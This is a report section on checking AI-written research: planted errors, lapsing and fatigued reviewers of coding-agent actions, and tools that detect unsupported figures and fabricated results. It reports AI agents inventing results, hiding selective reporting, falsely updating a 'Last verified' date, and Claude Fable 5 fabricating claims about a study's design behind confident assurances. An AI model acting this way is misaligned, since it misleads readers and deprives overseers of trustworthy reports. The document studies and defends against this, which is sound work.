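*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort keeps growing as the AI's error rate falls. With a fixed payment for each correct answer, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate, so cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% could make the same effort ten times as expensive. More complicated payment rules can only slow this growth.

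Their solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the organisation plants, not on how many the AI makes. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues tested the idea on statistical problems with simulated incentives. Epping and colleagues found some support for planted errors in a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where people received feedback on some of the images. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the images with feedback showed one than when a fifth did, even though cancerous cells were equally rare in the images without feedback.

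### Three checks that sometimes lapse

The charity could also add more stages of review. The following illustrative calculation uses invented rates. It assumes that three people check a summary at different stages, and that each catches 70% of the errors when they actually check it.

| What happens | Errors that get through all three checks |
|---|---|
| Every check happens, and the checks are independent | 2.7% |
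| Every check happens, but nobody can recognise a fifth of the errors | 20% |
| Each check really happens one time in five, independently | 64% |
| All three checks happen together one time in five and lapse together otherwise | 81% |

If three independent checks each catch 70% of errors, 0.3³, or 2.7%, of errors get through. If each check happens only one time in five, independently of the others, it catches 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, of errors on average, so 0.86³, or about 64%, get through. If all three checks are skipped together four times in five, every error gets through on those occasions and 2.7% get through the rest of the time, which averages about 81%.

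One check that always happened would let through only 30% of the errors, far fewer than three checks that usually lapse. A fourth check would reduce the 64% to 55%, but the 81% only to 80%. An organisation that suspects its checks are lapsing should therefore make one of them reliable before adding another.

The experiments on people don't measure how often checks lapse at work, or whether they lapse together, as they might under a shared deadline or when reviewers trust a colleague's sign-off. When the checks do happen, two people can do at least as well as a calculation that assumes they work independently predicts. In Cymek's first X-ray experiment, people working alone found 40% of the targets. Two independent inspectors with that rate would have found 64%, and pairs found 71%. But in the 2018 monitoring study, pairs did no better than one person until they expected individual feedback.

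The 70% rate is also too high for some errors. If each reviewer catches 31%, as in the hardest part of the emissions experiment, three independent checks miss 33% of errors. The actual share missed would probably be higher, because people who misunderstand the same rule tend to miss the same errors, much as Singh and Pawar's identical gates did.

### A reviewer who gets tired

More review can also be harmful if it tires the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a system that gives each action by a coding agent a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a person for approval. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is:

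*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. If *C* is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews. The rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking:

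| Capacity | Actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones run unchecked, but sending too many tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan says this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, not from measurements of people.

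It also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would do no harm under Turan's formula, because even a tired reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous ones. A coding agent usually needs an answer before it can continue, so its requests can't wait, but someone reviewing a research summary can trace the figures that matter most to the conclusion first and leave the rest until later.

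In Turan's formula, the average catch rate also falls as the summary gets longer. With a capacity of 25 and errors spread evenly through the text, it is about 94% over 40 figures and 48% over 125. By this formula, fatigue would be a minor problem for one of the charity's summaries and a serious one for a long report reviewed in a single sitting.

The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up, then gets worse along an S-shaped curve. One of their example curves starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. They based the general shape on research in psychology, but didn't measure it in people reviewing AI output. They assume that reviewers don't recover during a session and start each new one fresh, so their simulation can't show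 whether a short break would help.

Experiments on people fit some parts of these curves better than others. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous requests even early in a session, so Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is unrealistic. Turan acknowledges that this makes the simulation understate how much danger gets through. The testers' later decline is consistent with fatigue, but Cymek's participants showed no significant fall in detection over about an hour. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved with feedback, which fits a warm-up better than a steady decline, although six short programming tasks may not have been enough to tire anyone.

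## Tests of tools that detect unsupported figures

In Lijo's model, finding errors faster leaves fewer of them in the finished work. Software can speed up the search, and researchers have tested many programs that check figures automatically. The errors a program can catch depend mainly on what it compares the figures with, which may be the rest of the document, a catalogue of published papers, or the files that an agent left behind.

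### Arithmetic within the document

The simplest checks use only the text. If the charity's summary reports that 180 of 250 households (76%) were satisfied, a program can divide 180 by 250 and get 72%. It can also add up a column and compare the result with the stated total.

Psychologists built more specialised versions of this long before AI agents wrote reports. Epskamp and Nuijten's program statcheck checks the *p*-values in results such as "*t*(28) = 2.14, *p* = .04". According to the article *statcheck*, the program converts a paper to plain text, searches for results in this format, recalculates each *p*-value from the other numbers, and flags any that don't match. In this example the *p*-value has to be about .04, so statcheck would flag a reported value of .01.

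Statcheck rarely misjudges a result that it can read. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* gives its accuracy in flagging inconsistencies as 96.2% to 99.9%. But it misses many results altogether. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* reports that, in one comparison, statcheck read 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand. Most of those it missed were in tables or had an extra number in the middle. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* cites another comparison in which statcheck read 57.9%.

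A flag from statcheck isn't a sign that AI wrote the text, because nearly half of the 16,695 older psychology articles whose results it could read had at least one inconsistency.

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a way to check whether a reported average is possible when the data are whole numbers. Suppose 20 households rate their installer in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the summary gives an average of 4.12. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 82 gives an average of 4.10, and 83 gives 4.15, so no set of ratings can average 4.12. The test also works on percentages. If a survey of 847 people reports that 29.1% agreed, the figure is wrong, because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

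GRIM loses power as samples grow. With *N* people and an average given to two decimal places, roughly *N* of the 100 two-digit endings can occur. A random wrong average has about a 20% chance of passing with 20 people and a 75% chance with 75, and it always passes with 100 or more. A percentage given to one decimal place always passes with 1,000 or more people.

When Brown and Heathers tried the test on psychology articles, 36 of the 71 they could check contained at least one impossible average. They requested the data for 21 articles and received it for nine, all of which had at least one reporting error.

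These checks find only numbers that conflict with other numbers, so they miss both the charity's misdated 14% and Boeing's 8.3% rise. Research summaries also rarely include the sample sizes and test statistics that statcheck and GRIM need.

*TAB-AUDIT* (2026) uses a language model to measure how predictable a table's text and numbers are, and treats a mismatch between the two as a sign that the results were invented. The paper reports high detection rates with few false alarms, but presents the method as a way to choose papers for manual review. The method can't use code or logs, and it would probably miss two swapped column headings in a table of real results.

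### Whether the cited source exists

Other programs look up each reference in catalogues of published work. Two very large audits in 2026 used this approach to measure how many invented references had entered the scientific literature.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues scanned about 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). They published the results in May as a letter to *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

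In *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, Bove (2026) describes the near miss that led Topaz to begin the audit. An AI tool used to polish one of Topaz's own papers had inserted an invented source, and the journal queried it.

The other audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint archives (collections of papers that have usually not yet been peer reviewed). The researchers searched for each title in two large catalogues, used a language model to remove non-academic sources and clean up badly extracted titles, and looked for the rest on Google Scholar. Because some real references always fail such a search, they counted only failures above the rate from before ChatGPT's release. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025,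 with the last four months projected from the trend up to August.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, about twice the 4,046 that Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Part of the reason may be that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out 23% of them, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Invented references may be especially likely to lack one. The team also estimated how many of its detections were correct but not how many fakes it missed, as Practical Neurology notes. Its count is therefore best read as a minimum. The larger estimate assumes that the baseline stayed constant and doesn't identify which references are false.

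Ordinary review removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them passed moderation at arXiv, the largest of the preprint collections they studied. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references.

Commercial reference checkers miss many fakes too. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTZero's tool, which had exposed most of the errors in the consulting reports. The tool caught 338 of 467 false references found in real papers (72%), and the same share of 2,500 that the researchers had made by altering real references. The researchers counted a real paper cited with the wrong author or year as a false reference, so some of the misses were minor.

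False alarms are also common. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and people then had to check them by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found that most suspicious references were to real papers but had some details wrong or in a different form. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) therefore adds a category for references that a tool can't classify as real or fabricated. Its system correctly classified 97.55% of 2,450 test references, but these were synthetic and less messy than real reference lists.

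Even a perfect tool for checking that references exist would miss most unsupported figures, because a real source may not support the claim, as with KPMG's references. Checking whether a source supports a claim requires its text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark by Li and colleagues with 6,350 cases in which a real paper was cited wrongly. Automated verification was almost perfect when the cited paper was freely available, but its accuracy fell to between 66% and 80% when the paper was behind a paywall. A charity without journal subscriptions would have the same difficulty.

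### Finding the right entry in an agent's files

When an agent has run its own experiments or calculations, a program can search the agent's saved files for each number it reports. The simplest version searches for the value alone, but it accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported figures because most of them appear in the files but are used in the wrong place.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also asks whether the matching entry describes the right thing. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so it gives the same answer every time. It works in five steps:

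1. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. For each one it saves the surrounding text, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It lists the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, with the labels attached to them. It ignores the agent's notes, code and drafts, because a number that an agent merely wrote down isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
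3. It finds the entries that round to the number in the paper, leaving out bulk data such as very long lists.
4. It scores how well the words around each matching entry fit the words around the number in the paper.
5. It repeats the search with ten slightly different values, called decoys, and certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

The score in step 4 is:

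*s* = shared words / √(all different words in both × words around the claim)

Suppose a claim has nine distinct words around it and an entry has four. If they share three, they have 10 different words between them, and the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32. If they share only one, they have 12 different words between them, and the score is 1/√(12 × 9), or 0.10, which is too low.

The decoys are values close to the reported one, and they test whether its match could be a coincidence. For a reported value of 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If an entry that matches a decoy fits the sentence just as well, the match for the reported value proves little.

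The checker certified a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 in one paper because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38 that no decoy equalled. It did not certify a figure of 0.1000 that another paper gave as the result for one method. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11. The human annotator had also labelled this number as coming from the wrong source.

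Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified in the labelled sample, 78 (92%) were traceable to the right result. The word score provided nearly all the protection against misattributed figures, while the decoys mattered more for invented ones. With the word score alone, the checker would have certified 18.9% of a set of deliberately wrong values. Adding the decoys cut this to 1.3%.

However, the checker leaves most numbers undecided, certifying only about 23% of the numerical claims in such papers. Among those it didn't certify, annotators could trace 57% in one part of the sample and 72% in the other. Some of the misses occurred in sentences with several numbers, where the extra words diluted the score. In a summary with 40 figures, the checker could be expected to certify about nine. A reviewer would need to check the other 31 by hand, and most would turn out to be fine, so treating them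 as errors would be a serious mistake.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same passages, each with the three best-matching entries, and asked it to judge whether the number was traceable. It recognised far more of the supported figures, but also accepted almost three times as many unsupported ones, all of them misattributed:

| | Rule-based checker | AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
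| Supported figures accepted, out of 158 | 78 | About 150 |
| Unsupported figures accepted, out of 53 | 7 | 19 |
| Share of accepted figures that were unsupported | 8% | About 11% |

The AI verifier looks better in the last row, which is calculated from the other two, than in the raw count of mistakes. It accepted more bad figures largely because it accepted about twice as many figures overall. But letting through 19 of 53 is still a poor result for a reviewer who wants to stop errors.

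The two methods work best together. Both accepted 52 of the 129 claims that the researchers hadn't used to adjust any of the methods, and 51 of those 52 were traceable. A reviewer could reasonably skip figures that both methods accept and spend the time on the rest.

The checker's results also differ from those of the benchmark's AI judge for some agents. The checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's figures but only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's, although the judge had rated Opus 5.5's papers highly for integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 correctly reported the few headline numbers that the judge examined but left many others hard to trace. They haven't confirmed this with labelled claims.

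This checker would need some adaptation to work on the charity's summary, because the summary's evidence is a set of PDFs, not neatly labelled result files. The principle still applies, since the row and column headings around the 14% would show which year it belongs to.

### Reading the code and running it again

A number can match the right entry in a log and still be invented, if the program that wrote the log did not measure it. One AI-written paper reported a success rate of 85.5% for its method, but its code added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead of counting how often the method succeeded. A search of the results might well find the number under the right label, and rerunning the code would produce a similar one.

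Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, found this case with a tool that examines the code as well. (Hui Chen also led the earlier MLR-Bench study.) FabScore uses a coding agent, which first extracts the numerical results and figures from a paper as separate claims. It then reads the code and any saved logs, looking for contradictions or enough evidence to confirm a claim. If neither settles the matter, it runs the experiment again. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts. Across 144 AI-written papers, the results were as follows, with the two unverifiable verdicts combined:

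| Verdict | What it means | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| Unverifiable | The code is missing, or there is too little evidence | 28.8% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code does something different from what the paper describes | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The number conflicts with the logs or a new run | 3.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those the paper names | 1.4% |

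The last three rows add up to the 21.2% that Chen and colleagues call the fabrication rate. Their definition is much broader than the one used here. They count a number that an experiment really produced as fabricated if the paper misdescribes the experiment, and they also count results from the wrong run. The rate varied from 0.4% to 53.6% depending on where the papers came from, so the average is not very informative about any particular system.

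Human experts checked FabScore's findings on 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 flags the tool raised when it ran on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 270 of the 337 it raised when it ran on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4.

The experts didn't look for errors that the tool had missed, because searching entire papers would have taken too long. But Codex found 128 more confirmed problems than Claude Code did in the same papers. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in much the same way, Claude Code missed at least 47% of the problems that Codex found. A tool can therefore be right about almost everything it flags and still miss many errors, so a report with no flags may still contain some.

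FabScore also shows that checking the document alone can find few fabricated results. Of its 206 cases of result fabrication, only 2.9% were mainly due to a mathematically impossible value, the kind of error that tests like GRIM look for. In 85.9%, the reported value conflicted with the agent's saved logs or results.

FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in submissions to a conference for AI-written research. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of them (13.8%), usually because one part of the paper contradicted another. The exact percentage is uncertain because a language model classified whether each review covered each claim.

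### What false alarms cost

Most people who use AI to check a report will do something simpler, and ask a language model to list the problems. Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, tested how often such lists are right. Four AI judges looked for problems in papers by three automated research systems, and three people assessed 270 of the flags:

| Problem flagged | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|
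| Invented methodology | 92 of 102 |
| Faked experimental results | 64 of 85 |
| Mathematical errors | 15 of 21 |
| Nonexistent or incorrect citations | 32 of 62 |
| All | 203 of 270 (75%) |

A fourth person reassessed 90 of the flags and agreed with the original verdict on 69, so the human judgements are also somewhat uncertain.

AI judges can do better on some tasks. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), people confirmed 96% of 97 flags that the judge had labelled as major contradictions. Such flags are probably easier to get right than a mixture of large and small problems.

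If each flag took ten minutes to check, the 67 false alarms in the YouRA study would have cost about 11 hours. That may be a fair price for finding 203 real problems. But the balance becomes much worse when errors are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong figures and also flags 5% of correct ones:

| In 1,000 figures | 200 are wrong | 20 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures flagged | 160 | 16 |
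| Correct figures flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 25% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but in the second, three out of four flags are false. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss flags without opening the source. A tool that worked well on error-filled test papers could therefore be much less useful for an ordinary summary.

Citation flags were the least reliable in the YouRA study, but they are among the quickest to check, since a reviewer can usually search for the title in under a minute. Checking a flag on a calculated average may take far longer. A useful flag would include the passage or log entry that conflicts with the figure, so that the reviewer can see at once whether the flag is a false alarm.

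### Pipelines that record provenance as they run

All these tools try to work out afterwards where a number came from. A pipeline can instead save that information when it first finds or calculates the number. For the charity's 14%, the record might contain the document, page, row and column heading, plus "2022" and "participating households". For the five-point fall in the saving, it would contain the two percentages and the subtraction. A reviewer could then go straight to the source cell, and software could compare the record with the text at each handoff.

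YouRA, the research system that Woo and colleagues built, keeps a central file of each hypothesis, its test results and pointers to the evidence. A hypothesis can't advance until it passes its required tests. After each experiment, a detector looks for mock data and results typed directly into the code, and sends any it finds back for repair. Before the system writes the paper, it labels each prediction as supported, partly supported, refuted or inconclusive. A reviewer agent later compares the numbers in the draft with a separate list of correct values.

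Two other AI models classified the data behind the finished papers. They agreed that 27 of YouRA's 30 papers used real data, compared with 17 of 30 for AI Scientist V2 and 11 of 30 for MLR-Agent, two earlier systems. But YouRA's papers didn't have clearly fewer false claims than AI Scientist V2's. After correcting for false alarms, Woo and colleagues estimated 317 problems in YouRA's papers, 298 in AI Scientist V2's and 429 in MLR-Agent's. The difference between YouRA and AI Scientist V2 could easily be due to chance.

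It is also hard to tell how much the record itself contributed. YouRA had access to more tools than the other systems, which may have helped it find real data. When the researchers removed the central record, the papers' average score from AI judges fell by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, and the judges mentioned numbers that disagreed between sections. The researchers don't report how many false claims those papers contained. The evidence suggests that a persistent record improves papers overall, but doesn't yet show that it reduces unsupported figures.

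A record that agents write themselves can also be wrong. YouRA's agents write to the central file directly, and agents at Failure-First updated a "Last verified" date without verifying anything. It would be safer for the harness to save the query, the file and the returned value automatically, and let the agent choose only which saved value to use. The agent could still choose the wrong value, but it couldn't invent an entry.

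### What a person must still judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues stress that their checker certifies where a number came from, not whether the work behind it was sound. They point to Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning this selection only in passing or not at all. Each result could be traced to a real run, but little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed selection that went beyond the rules. The forecasting model that beat a failed neural network was a similar case.

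A reviewer therefore has to ask questions that a search can't answer, such as what the figure was compared with, how many attempts the agent made, and whether the measure is the one the reader needs. For the charity, a reviewer might ask whether the households that received grants were already cutting their gas use before the insulation went in. *FARS* (2026), the automated research system with the lowest rate in FabScore's tests, separates these tasks. Human experts assess the hypotheses, methods and contribution of its papers, and a separate integrity audit compares each paper with its files.

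Correct numbers can also make the claims around them seem more reliable than they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an incident from its own preparation, when Claude Fable 5 was helping the author review the draft. The model presented accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported claims about how the study worked, including one that misdescribed a program's purpose. A tool that checked only the numbers would have missed all three. The author noticed that the model's account of the design was inconsistent and opened the source documents despite its assurances. The model then admitted that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the claims.
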